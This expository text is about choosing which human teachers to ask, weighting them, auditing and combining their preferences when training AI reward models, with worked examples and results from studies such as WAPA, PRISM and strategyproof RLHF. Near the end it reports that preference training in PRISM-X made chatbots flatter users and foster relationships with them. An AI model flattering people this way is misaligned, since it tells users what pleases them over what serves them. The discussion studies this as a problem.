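### What each rule needs to know

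Even with the right weights, the best teacher to ask depends on how the developers will combine the answers. In the earlier example with three options, 51% of teachers rate A, B and C at 4, 3 and 0.5; 30% rate them at 0, 5 and 4; and 19% rate them at 0, 1 and 10.

Average utility depends on everyone's ratings, but mistakes about large groups matter more. Overestimating the 51% group's rating of B by one point raises B's average by 0.51, while the same mistake about the 19% group raises it by 0.19. To estimate an average, survey statisticians recommend dividing questions in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its answers. In the 90% and 20% example, the first group would get 43 questions and the second 57, and the resulting estimate would be hardly more precise than one from an even split.

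Under the max-min rule, a group's size has no effect. B's narrow win over C depends on the 19%'s rating of B and the 51%'s rating of C, so the learner needs to know those ratings most precisely. The 30% could lower their rating of B from 5 to 0.6 without changing the winner. But the learner doesn't know in advance which group will be worst off, so it has to start by asking all of them. Dividing questions in proportion to group size would be a poor plan, because a group with 5% of the population would supply only five of 100 answers, which leaves a standard error of about 0.22 on a win rate near 50%.

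If the developers want the Copeland or instant-runoff winner, the learner can often stop asking teachers early. Once 51 out of 100 teachers have named A as their favourite, the other 49 can't change the result.

### Asking only what could still change the winner

Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols* (2011), turned this kind of early stopping into a general method based on minimax regret. At any point, the program knows part of each teacher's ranking. For each option, it considers every way of completing the rankings and finds the one that puts the option furthest behind a rival:

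maximum regret of A = largest possible value of (a rival's score − A's score)

The option with the smallest maximum regret is the provisional winner. The program stops when that regret reaches 0, because no further answers could put another option ahead.

Suppose five teachers are ranking A, B and C, and the developers use the Borda count, which gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The table shows how far B and C could be ahead of A on each teacher's ranking.

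| Teacher | Known so far | B's largest possible lead | C's largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then B, then C | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | A, then B, then C | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | A over B | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | B over A | +2 | +2 |
| 5 | Nothing | +2 | +2 |
| Total | | +1 | +1 |

A's maximum regret is 1. The same calculation gives 5 for B and 9 for C, so A is the provisional winner. The program now asks teacher 5 to compare A with B. If the teacher prefers B, the largest possible totals for B and C both stay at 1, and the program asks another question. If the teacher prefers A, B's largest possible total falls to −2 and C's to 0, so A is certain to win or tie. Completing all the rankings would have taken four to seven questions.

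In larger problems, the program finds the rival with the largest possible lead over the provisional winner, then looks for the teacher and question that could reduce that lead the most. Asking some teachers more questions than others doesn't give them more weight, because each teacher contributes one ranking to the count. An unanswered question widens the range of possible results but doesn't reduce that teacher's influence.

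Lu and Boutilier tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 complete ballots from the 2002 election in Dublin North, which had 12 candidates. The table gives the average number of comparisons per person needed to establish the Borda winner.

| How the program chose questions | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| By minimax regret | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| At random | 20.6 | 31.2 |
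| To learn as much as possible about the rankings | 20.6 | 31.8 |
| By sorting each person's options in full | 25 | 33 |

The regret method needed over 40% fewer comparisons than random selection. Selecting comparisons to learn as much as possible about the rankings did no better than random selection, because much of that information did not affect who won. The regret method's advantage was larger when an approximate winner was good enough. On the Dublin ballots, it reduced the worst-case error to 18% of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons per person, while random selection needed 24.0.

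People can also name their next favourite, which gives several comparisons at once. Finding the winner took 3.4 such answers per person on the sushi data, compared with 5.5 under random selection, and 5.5 on the Dublin North data, compared with 8.4.

These savings depend on people's preferences having some pattern. Lu and Boutilier cite proofs that, in the worst case, finding a Borda or Copeland winner requires almost everyone's full ranking. Their own simulations came close to this worst case when the rankings were almost random.

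The experiments took answers from stored rankings, so the answers contained no mistakes. The method treats every answer as certain, and one wrong answer could make it rule out the true winner. It is also slow because it asks one question at a time, choosing each in light of the previous answers. The sushi test used about 59,000 comparisons. Lu and Boutilier describe a method by Kalech and colleagues that asks each voter for more information at a time, in a few rounds, but that method doesn't guarantee the quality of the winner.

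If the developers stop early, their choice of questions can affect the outcome. Suppose they stop after asking only teacher 4 to compare A with B. B's maximum regret would be 9 and the others' would be 10, so B would win because of one teacher's answer. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) studies this kind of risk as an attack on elections with incomplete preferences. Reporting the remaining regret along with the winner would at least show how little the developers had established.

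The method also has a narrower purpose than most reward learning. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another, while accurate estimates of each stakeholder's utilities do. A hospital committee choosing between five allocation policies could use minimax regret. A chatbot keeps producing new responses, so its developers would have to start asking again for each new set.

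### Filling the gaps with simulated answers

A program can predict missing answers instead of assuming the worst about them. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (2019) cites earlier work that reconstructed missing comparisons from the rankings already collected. Language models can now make similar predictions from a written profile of each person, though they are much more accurate for some people than for others.

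Developers already divide labelling between people and AI. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) presents one method, which Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Should We Listen to More?*. The method predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses the predictions to choose which comparisons to send to people. Miranda and colleagues tested it on reward models and on picking the best of several responses, but left open whether it would help with further training of a language model.

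Predicted performance doesn't show whose preferences the AI labels get wrong. Ding and colleagues designed their own method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), for this problem. It starts with a set of personas (people described by written profiles) and the same number of comparisons for each. For each comparison, a small language model estimates the probability that the persona prefers the first response. The learner can replace a limited number of these estimates with human answers, and the rest stay in the training data.

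A persona's utility here means the accuracy of its labels. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the label and the persona's actual choice, and a human answer counts as having no error. The developers try to maximise

J = sum over personas of w · (U + ε)^ρ / ρ

where U is a persona's utility, w is its weight and ε is a small constant, set to 0.5 in the main experiments. When ρ = 0, a logarithm takes the place of the power. Setting ρ = 1 and giving everyone the same weight maximises average accuracy. Lower values of ρ give more priority to personas whose labels are poor, as in the power means described earlier. Developers can also give a chosen target group a higher weight. Ding and colleagues use the example of a tutoring program that gives priority to students who prefer guided questions to short answers.

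A human answer raises welfare by approximately

(s/M) · w · (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where M is the number of comparisons per persona and s is the expected error that the answer would remove. The last factor favours people with poor labels. At ρ = −5, removing the same amount of error is worth 1.56 times as much for a persona with a utility of 0.8 as for one with 0.9. If the second persona belongs to a target group with double weight, it still comes first.

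Nobody knows the true error before asking, so WAPA estimates it with three larger language models. If p is the small model's probability and μ is the average of the larger models' probabilities, then

s = (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

| Small model | Larger models | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

The first term is large when the small model disagrees with the larger ones, and the second when the larger models can't predict the answer. A persona that chose at random would therefore have an expected error of about 0.25 on every comparison and could lead to many questions for humans, even though the answers would contain only noise. If the teachers shared a goal, a learner would avoid such a teacher. WAPA's guarantees cover people who want different things, but WAPA treats each human answer as correct.

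Developers who worry about careless answers could drop the second term. Ding and colleagues found that doing so changed average accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points, but when a target group had priority, it lowered that group's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

### Why the greedy choice is optimal

WAPA uses a greedy algorithm to choose the whole list of questions for people before anyone answers. It adds the comparison with the largest estimated gain in welfare, raises the corresponding persona's estimated utility, and repeats until it has used up the budget.

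Ding and colleagues prove that taking the largest available gain in welfare at each step produces the largest possible total, though this strategy often leads to a poor overall plan in other problems. It works here because the gains for each persona never increase from one question to the next, and a question to one persona doesn't affect the gains for the others. The algorithm takes each persona's comparisons in order of expected error, largest first, so each answer removes no more error than the one before. As long as ρ is at most 1, a given reduction in error also adds no more welfare as the persona's utility rises.

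The proof applies to the estimated welfare, with all the models' predictions held fixed. If the larger models' predictions for a group are wrong in the same way as the small model's, WAPA can maximize the estimated welfare and still send that group too few questions. The proof also doesn't show that a language model trained on the labels will serve people in the way the welfare function is meant to ensure.

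### Results for the labels

The main experiments used Roleplay, a dataset of synthetic personas with preferences generated by a language model. Ding and colleagues report most results for four of its collections, named after Africa, Asia, North America and Europe. The Africa collection has 77 personas with 612 comparisons each, so the main budget of 20% allowed 9,424 "human" answers. These answers were the dataset's own labels, which the researchers revealed after WAPA had made its choices. They picked a tenth of the personas at random as the target group.

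They compared WAPA with random selection and four other rules. One picks the comparisons on which the small model is least certain, and another picks those on which the larger models disagree. Both could use the same welfare weights as WAPA. The other two, APL and BAL-PM, are existing methods that don't account for who benefits. The table shows label accuracy for the Africa collection, on a scale where giving every comparison a 50% probability would score 75. "Priority" means double weight for the target group and ρ = −5.

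| Source of the labels | Average | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% human, random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20% human, BAL-PM | 87.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| 20% human, disagreement between larger models, priority | 87.4 | 83.2 | 90.9 |
| 20% human, WAPA, equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% human, WAPA, priority | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| 20% human, best possible choice under priority | 96.7 | 95.1 | 99.6 |

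Random selection removed a fifth of the error, as expected when people answer a fifth of the questions. WAPA with equal weights removed 47% of it. Across all four collections and both settings, it beat the best alternative by 2.9 to 3.2 points on average and by 3.2 to 4.6 points for the worst-served tenth. It also led at every budget from 1% to 40%.

However, WAPA had more information than some of the methods it was compared with. The larger models processed about 510 million tokens of text to make the Roleplay predictions, while the rule based on the small model's uncertainty needed none of this processing. The methods therefore used different amounts of computing, although they used the same number of human answers.

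The welfare settings changed who received those answers. With ρ = 1, doubling the target group's weight raised its accuracy by 9 to 10 points and sent it more than a third of all questions. In the Africa collection, people answered over 70% of the group's comparisons, which left fewer human labels for everyone else. Lowering ρ to −5 limited this effect, because each answer raised the group's accuracy and lowered its priority for the next one. Without a target group, the same change in ρ improved the worst-served tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

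Giving priority to people who start out badly served doesn't necessarily help those who end up worst served. When Ding and colleagues gave priority to the tenth of personas with the lowest initial estimated accuracy, that group's labels improved by 3.3 to 3.8 points over the equal-weight setting. But accuracy for the tenth who ended up worst served fell by 0.2 to 0.6 points, because other personas had become the worst served.

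A second test used answers from 3,130 real people in four regions of the United States, taken from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions about politics and society. WAPA again had the highest average accuracy and the best result for the worst-served tenth. In the South, though, when the target group had priority, choosing questions by disagreement between the larger models served that group better by about one point.

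The survey results also show how badly a model can simulate people. Before any human answers, accuracy was between 42 and 44 in every region, while giving each option the same probability would have scored between 60 and 67, depending on the number of options. Even with 20% human answers, WAPA's average was only 57 to 60. The method chose useful questions, but for these people the developers would have done better to fill in the missing answers with equal probabilities than with the small model's predictions.

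### Results after training

More accurate labels are useful only if they improve the system trained on them. Ding and colleagues trained the small language model on each set of Roleplay labels with Direct Preference Optimization, giving it the persona's profile with each prompt. They tested how well each trained model predicted choices on new comparisons. The table shows the Africa results for personas in the training data.

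| Training labels | Average | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 83.4 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| 20% human, random | 84.1 | 79.6 | 83.1 |
| 20% human, BAL-PM | 84.3 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| 20% human, WAPA, equal weights | 84.7 | 81.1 | 84.0 |
| 20% human, WAPA, priority | 84.8 | 81.2 | 84.0 |
| All true labels | 85.0 | 81.8 | 84.1 |

Training on true labels alone instead of AI labels alone improved the average by only 1.4 to 1.9 points. With the priority setting, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of that improvement across all four collections, for both familiar and new personas. BAL-PM achieved 50% to 59%, and random selection roughly 36% to 43%. WAPA's lead over BAL-PM was 0.3 to 0.5 points on average and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-served tenth.

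The priorities had almost no effect on the trained model. In the Africa collection, giving the target group priority raised the accuracy of its labels from 90.4 to 94.4, but the trained model predicted the group's choices equally well with or without priority. In a wider test on two collections, four welfare settings changed each result by at most 0.13 points. This is possibly because the target group was a random selection of personas with no particular tastes in common, so extra answers from its members taught the model little about the group. Priority might matter more for a group with distinctive preferences.

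Ding and colleagues also asked 13 people to rank responses from four of the trained models by how well they suited a persona. On average, WAPA's responses ranked ahead of those from random selection and about level with those from the model trained on true labels. The true-label model's responses ranked first 38% of the time, while WAPA's did 27% of the time. The study covered 96 selected cases, and the raters did not report whether responses suited their own preferences.

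"Welfare" in WAPA therefore means how accurately the training data represent a person, not how satisfied that person is with what the system does. The trained model also receives each persona's profile, so it can respond to each one differently. But when one decision affects everyone, accurate labels do not determine whose preference should prevail.

Filling gaps with model predictions avoids the weighting problem from the start of this section, since each persona contributes the same number of comparisons, but biased predictions can bring it back. Suppose the learner has human answers for the whole first group, which picks A 90% of the time, but for only a fifth of the second, which picks A 20% of the time. If a model predicts that the rest of the second group would pick A 40% of the time, the combined rate for A is 63% instead of 55%. Weighting the human answers instead would avoid this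 bias but give a less precise estimate.

### Other ways to choose among people who disagree

Few other recent methods choose between teachers with different values. Ding and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their method is the first to use a welfare function to allocate human feedback for this kind of training data. Their review of research on serving people with diverse preferences lists three methods that choose whose feedback to collect, two of them from 2026. One of the 2026 methods, by Mahbub and colleagues, collects answers to uncertain questions for poorly represented personas and uses the answers to steer a model through its prompt. The third method, published by van der Meer and colleagues in 2024, selects annotators who will supply a range of judgements on subjective language tasks.

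The other 2026 method, *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), shares some researchers with WAPA. It chooses both the question and the respondents to predict how a whole population would answer a survey. In each round, a language model picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about everyone's remaining answers. A second model groups people by their background and previous answers. The program then questions one representative from each group and predicts everyone else's answers.

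The researchers trained the models on people from the southern United States and tested them on people from the West. When the program could question 10% of respondents per round in a national election survey, its accuracy on unasked questions after one round was 17% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative. After four rounds, it was 13% higher. Planning several questions ahead brought little further improvement.

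Asking representatives works less well for people who resemble nobody else. In one test with 10% of respondents questioned per round, the program predicted 49% of all answers correctly, but only 32% for the 5% of people whose answers helped the most. With 50% questioned, the figures were 51% and 56%. Part of the rise from 32% to 56% follows from how the researchers defined this group. A developer who reports only the average could miss how poorly the program predicts these people when it asks few of them.

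The method predicts survey answers and doesn't learn a reward, so a developer would still need a rule for combining the predicted preferences. Freedman's pipeline combines preferences by having a jury of personal rewards vote on each response, but it has no comparable method for choosing the jurors. She drew equal numbers at random from each century, so each century gets the same number of votes however many people lived in it. She left better selection methods to future work, and one alternative she mentions is justified representation, which guarantees representation to every sufficiently large group.

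## Checking whose preferences the learned reward reflects

An auditor can find out whose preferences shaped a reward by checking each step from the teachers' recruitment to the finished model. This requires records of who gave each answer, which answers the developers removed and how they combined the rest.

### Tracing the answers

The auditor first checks which people the developers could have asked. If the developers recruited only English speakers from one crowdwork site, no later correction can supply the views of people who don't speak English.

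The next step is to count how many people from each group took part, how many answers they gave and on which subjects. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast reward learning with the usual model of an election, in which a fixed set of voters ranks every candidate. In reward learning, there is no guarantee about which teachers judge which responses. A group could supply a tenth of all answers and still have no influence on how a chatbot discusses religion if its members received only questions about cooking.

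Filters and weights can then change each group's share. If a group supplies 20% of the answers, and a quality check removes half of them but only a tenth of everybody else's, the group's share of the training data falls to about 12%. A majority vote before training can remove all of the group's influence on contested questions.

The auditor also needs to know which rule the developers used to combine the remaining answers, and should repeat the calculation with at least one other rule. If a different option wins, the result depends on the developers' choice of rule as well as on the teachers' answers.

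Finally, the auditor tests the reward separately for each group, using choices that the developers held back from training. Suppose two groups agree on 70% of comparisons and give opposite answers on the other 30%, and the larger group supplies 90% of the test answers. The table shows how often a reward that mostly follows the larger group predicts people's choices correctly.

| Group | Where the groups agree | Where they disagree | All comparisons |
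|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 95% | 90% | 93.5% |
| Smaller group | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Everyone | 95% | 82% | 91.1% |

When the groups disagree, the reward is wrong about the smaller group's choice nine times out of ten. This is easy to miss because the overall accuracy of 91% looks excellent, and the smaller group's 69.5% could be mistaken for ordinary noise.

Comparing accuracy between groups takes a large test when one group is small. If accuracy is around 80%, an auditor needs about 500 answers from each group to detect a difference of five percentage points. If the smaller group supplies 5% of the test answers, the whole test needs about 10,000 answers. It needs more if each person answers many questions, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

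A learned reward may predict a group's answers less accurately because its members are less consistent, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the developers neglected the group. If people repeat their own answers 75% of the time and are equally consistent on every question, even a perfect prediction of their usual choice would be right only about 85% of the time. An auditor should therefore ask some questions twice and compare the accuracy for each group with the highest accuracy that its members' consistency allows.

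The choice of groups matters too, because an audit that treated Malaysians as one group would miss how their views differ by ethnicity and region. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 49% of young Malaysians favored keeping privileges for Malays and indigenous peoples, and 48% favored treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment.

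Testing only on new answers from the same teachers also doesn't show whether the reward fits other people. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and new people. The auditor should therefore keep all of some teachers' answers out of training and use them for testing. The auditor should also ask people to judge the trained system's own responses, because a reward that passes the test can still produce a system that people dislike.

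### How teachers differ

Few public datasets record enough about teachers for an audit like this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, which links people's ratings to detailed profiles and which Liu and colleagues used to test their selection method. PRISM covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples of about 300 each from the UK and the US that the researchers matched to census figures. Participants described their background and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. For each opening message, they rated up to four responses from different language models on a sliding scale. The data include 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person.

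Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to test how the choice of teachers affects other people. They repeatedly drew a small panel from the US or UK sample, let it pick its favourite of 21 language models, and measured how well that model suited everybody else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model with low average ratings. Panels of 100 American men picked models that suited the US sample as a whole less well than the models picked by representative panels of the same size.

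Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to make slightly better choices for the whole sample than representative panels did, but worse choices for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panels.

No model suited most people. When American participants saw the most popular model's response beside up to three others, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four. Some of these choices probably reflect one good or bad response rather than a lasting preference. Differences between regions are also uncertain. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, but panels of 100 people drawn at random also produced quite different rankings.

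PRISM covers 75 countries but samples a narrow population. All participants spoke English and worked through one crowdwork site, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The chatbots' responses also limited what participants could express, because a teacher's choice among responses can't reveal a preference that none of them reflects.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project led by researchers at Meta. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. For most prompts, the researchers had selected three responses that varied either from traditional to secular values or from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. The fourth was a language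 model's default response, which the researchers left out of their main analysis.

People's choices spread widely over both scales in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both scales, though the other 59% wouldn't necessarily dislike the models' responses. Although the GPT-4o judge that classified the responses was right on only 80% to 91% of examples with known labels, people clearly differed more than the models did.

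This matters for reward learning because developers usually collect comparisons by sampling several responses from a model. When four responses were sampled this way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. Four training methods learned preferences on both scales better from these responses than from PRISM's, which came from 21 models. An auditor should therefore check which responses teachers could choose from as well as who the teachers were.

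Zhang and colleagues used the new prompt to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so researchers can compare groups' answers to the same questions. Teachers explained 44% of their choices in writing, and these explanations can help distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference in values.

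Even when people differ, learning each person's preferences separately may improve a chatbot only slightly over pooling them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years later. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an unmodified Llama model, one was given a description of the participant, one was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and one was trained on the pooled preferences but also learned personal parameters from the participant's own ratings. Participants preferred both trained versions to the other two, but the personalized version was only marginally better than the pooled one.

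That result counts against the idea that pooling serves most people badly. But the personal version learned from only a few dozen old ratings per participant, and a small average difference could hide a large one for a minority. A model trained on pooled data can also adapt to people indirectly when those who ask different questions want different things.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. The simulated users ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order, but they predicted individual judgements much less accurately than people's own repeated answers did. They also resembled one another more than real users do. An auditor who used them to represent a minority could therefore miss the differences the audit is meant to find.

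### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't audit most commercial systems in this way because developers publish little about their teachers. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 says the company hires workers through data-labelling platforms to select preferred responses and test safety, and requires fair pay and safe working conditions. The card doesn't break the workers down by country, age or language. Community Alignment is much more open, but it is a research dataset and doesn't show whose answers trained Meta's products.

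Some developers have asked the public about the written rules that guide their systems. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and compared their judgements of responses with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes to it, mainly to clarify the wording, and postponed or rejected other changes.

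Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2023 with about 1,000 Americans, who proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The company trained an experimental model on the resulting principles, and in 2024 it added one of them, about respect for disabled people, to the rules for Claude 3.

Both exercises had a visible effect, but the companies chose the participants and decided which suggestions to accept. A change to a written rule also doesn't show that the trained system follows the rule or serves the people who asked for the change. An auditor would still have to test the system on those people's choices.

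### When reliability scores exclude people

A developer can recruit a balanced group of teachers and still rely mainly on some of them, because the choice of whom to ask depends on estimates of β, which may correlate with seniority, education or culture. Freedman and colleagues raise this risk and add that a learner that takes fees into account could reinforce existing inequality if experts charge more because they come from privileged groups.

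Suppose a teacher gives the same answer 95% of the time when asked twice, but her culture leads her to disagree with the majority on 30% of questions. If the learner treats the majority's answers as correct, her accuracy is about 70%, which corresponds to a β of 0.85 if utility gaps are 1. Her consistency implies a β of about 3.6. A learner that uses the lower figure will rarely ask her.

Freedman and colleagues suggest auditing the estimates for bias and placing fairness constraints on how the learner distributes its questions. They don't test either safeguard or estimate the resources it would require, but simple calculations give a rough idea.

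An audit can compare how often each group's members agree with the majority to how often they repeat their own answers when asked the same question again. If 100 members of a group each answer five questions twice, and about 90% of the answers match, the standard error of the repeat rate is roughly 1.3 percentage points. This requires 500 extra answers per group. If a group's members often disagree with the majority but usually repeat their own answers, questions with known answers can help show whether they hold different values or share a mistake.

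The audit also requires personal information. Teachers may not want to reveal their religion or ethnicity to an employer, and those who decline may differ from those who agree.

Reserving questions for a group with lower β reduces the average information per answer if the estimates of β are correct. Suppose one group has β = 2.4 and another has β = 1, everyone shares the same goal, and a typical utility gap is 1. An answer then gives 0.44 units of information about the size of the gap if it comes from the first group and 0.20 if it comes from the second. If the developers reserve 30% of questions for the second group, the average falls to 0.37, so they need about 20% more answers to reach the same precision as asking only the first group. If the second group actually has different values, the reserved questions provide information that the learner would otherwise miss.

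Reserving questions for a group has little effect if the developers then use the same β estimates to give that group's answers less weight, so they would need to audit the weights as well. Scoring teachers by agreement with the majority also gives them a reason to give the answers they expect from others, which would make the data look more reliable while hiding disagreement.

### Why a teacher might exaggerate

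Teachers may also misreport their preferences to influence the result. Suppose three people are choosing between options A and B, and the developers pick the option with the higher average utility. Two people value A 2 units more than B, and the third values B 3 units more than A. A wins because its total utility is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 unit higher. If the third person can exaggerate her preference to more than 4 units, B wins. She gains 3 units, while the other two lose 4 in total.

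She can exaggerate her preference even though each comparison allows only two answers. With β = 1, someone with her preference would pick B about 95 times in 100. If she picks it 99 times, the estimated gap is ln(99), or about 4.6, and B wins. An unusually careful teacher with the same preference would give the same answers, so the developers couldn't tell whether she was exaggerating.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a method strategyproof if no teacher can expect a better result by answering as if they had different utilities, whatever the other teachers do. They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. The first maximises average utility, and the second, MaxMin-RLHF, protects the worst-off group. With the first method, one dishonest teacher can make the result almost arbitrarily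 bad. In their example, the teacher exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

They also prove that honesty has a price. With k teachers, every strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof treats reward learning as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. When there are at least three possible outcomes, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. (A rule that uses chance can mix rules of these kinds.)

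Suppose each of three teachers has a favourite response worth 1 to that teacher and 0 to the others, and a fourth response, a compromise, is worth 0.95 to everyone. Following any one teacher, or one drawn at random, gives an average utility of 0.33, while the compromise gives 0.95. A choice between two fixed responses might not include the compromise. These are worst cases, so the theorem doesn't imply that a method with 1,000 teachers will usually lose 99.9% of the possible utility.

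Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that each teacher's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the system can adjust each feature independently. Their method estimates every teacher's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses behaviour that does well even under the least favourable plausible weights.

In the example with three people, the preferences for A are 2, 2 and −3, so the median is 2 and A wins. The third person can't change the result by exaggerating, even if she reports −100, because the median doesn't depend on how strongly she prefers B. For the same reason, A would still win if her true preference were −10, although B would then have a much higher average utility.

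With estimated weights, a teacher can still gain a little by lying, but the upper limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per teacher. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best average utility as the number of teachers grows, provided each gives enough answers. The proof relies on the median of the teachers' weights approaching their mean. But if 60% of a population has a weight of 1 on some feature and 40% has a weight of −4, the median stays at 1 and the mean at −1 however many teachers the developers recruit. The independence assumption is also hard to meet, because a chatbot can't make an answer much more thorough without making it longer.

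Payments can also discourage lying. Park and colleagues design a mechanism that attaches a cost to teachers' reports so that honesty is their best strategy. In the standard auction version, each person pays for the loss their report causes others. The third person above would pay 4 units to gain 3, so she would have no reason to exaggerate. But charging people to give their opinion is often impractical, and it requires measuring money and utility in a common unit.

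*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to discourage people from misrepresenting their preferences. In an assistance game, an AI system helps a person without knowing the person's goal at the start. In the version with several people, each of them works for a while before the system acts, and the system infers their preferences from that work. Someone who pretends to care about only one task has to neglect others that they value. If people get a large enough share of the total benefit from their own work, they lose more by lying than they gain. This doesn't carry over directly to crowdworkers, who lose nothing by exaggerating when they compare two chatbot responses.

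It is unclear how often teachers answer strategically. Dai and Fleisig consider this less pressing when there are very many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. They suggest that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems. That seems plausible for a paid worker who is one of thousands and never uses the finished system. Strategic answers are a greater risk when a few people supply most of the answers, or when an organised group knows that its feedback will affect a system it cares about.

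### Who should have a say

An audit can show that a reward serves one group better than another, but it can't determine which groups the system ought to serve. One view is that everyone affected should have a say, including people who never use the system, such as tenants when a chatbot helps landlords choose between applicants. But nobody can list everyone a general-purpose system affects, and many of those people have never seen it. A representative sample is a practical substitute, though it will include few members of small groups unless the developers recruit more of them.

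Asking users is easier, and they know what they want from the product. But their preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's, as with the landlords. In PRISM-X, training on human preferences made chatbots flatter people more and do more to build relationships with them. Participants rewarded this behaviour in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that it could be harmful over time.

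The case for relying on experts is strongest for factual questions. A doctor can judge better than a patient whether a treatment will work, but is no better placed to decide how many side effects the patient should accept for another year of life. Direct experience can also be a kind of expertise, for instance when people judge whether a response demeans a group they belong to.

Developers can argue that they are responsible for their products and can apply one policy consistently. But they profit from those products, and the people affected have no vote on the developers' decisions. Even a developer who asks the public chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

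Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use the theory of collective decisions to address these questions. The theory offers ways to compare choices about who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it, which developers ordinarily make without discussion. A critic can reply that voting theory usually starts with a fixed set of voters and options. It can help compare the consequences of including different groups, but it can't establish who has a right to vote. The approach is still useful because people can challenge an explicit rule more easily than one hidden in the training code.

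In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values, because a choice between two options leaves out the reasons behind it and some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people concerned should negotiate those standards. Chatbots that learn to flatter people are evidence for part of this criticism, because a good assistant should sometimes tell people what they don't want to hear.

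One reply is that people also disagree about standards, so someone still has to combine their views. Halpern and colleagues similarly describe written constitutions for AI as products of aggregation. Standards would reduce the problem if people agreed on them more than on individual responses. PRISM suggests that this depends on the standard. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average. They rated the importance of an AI system reflecting their values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.
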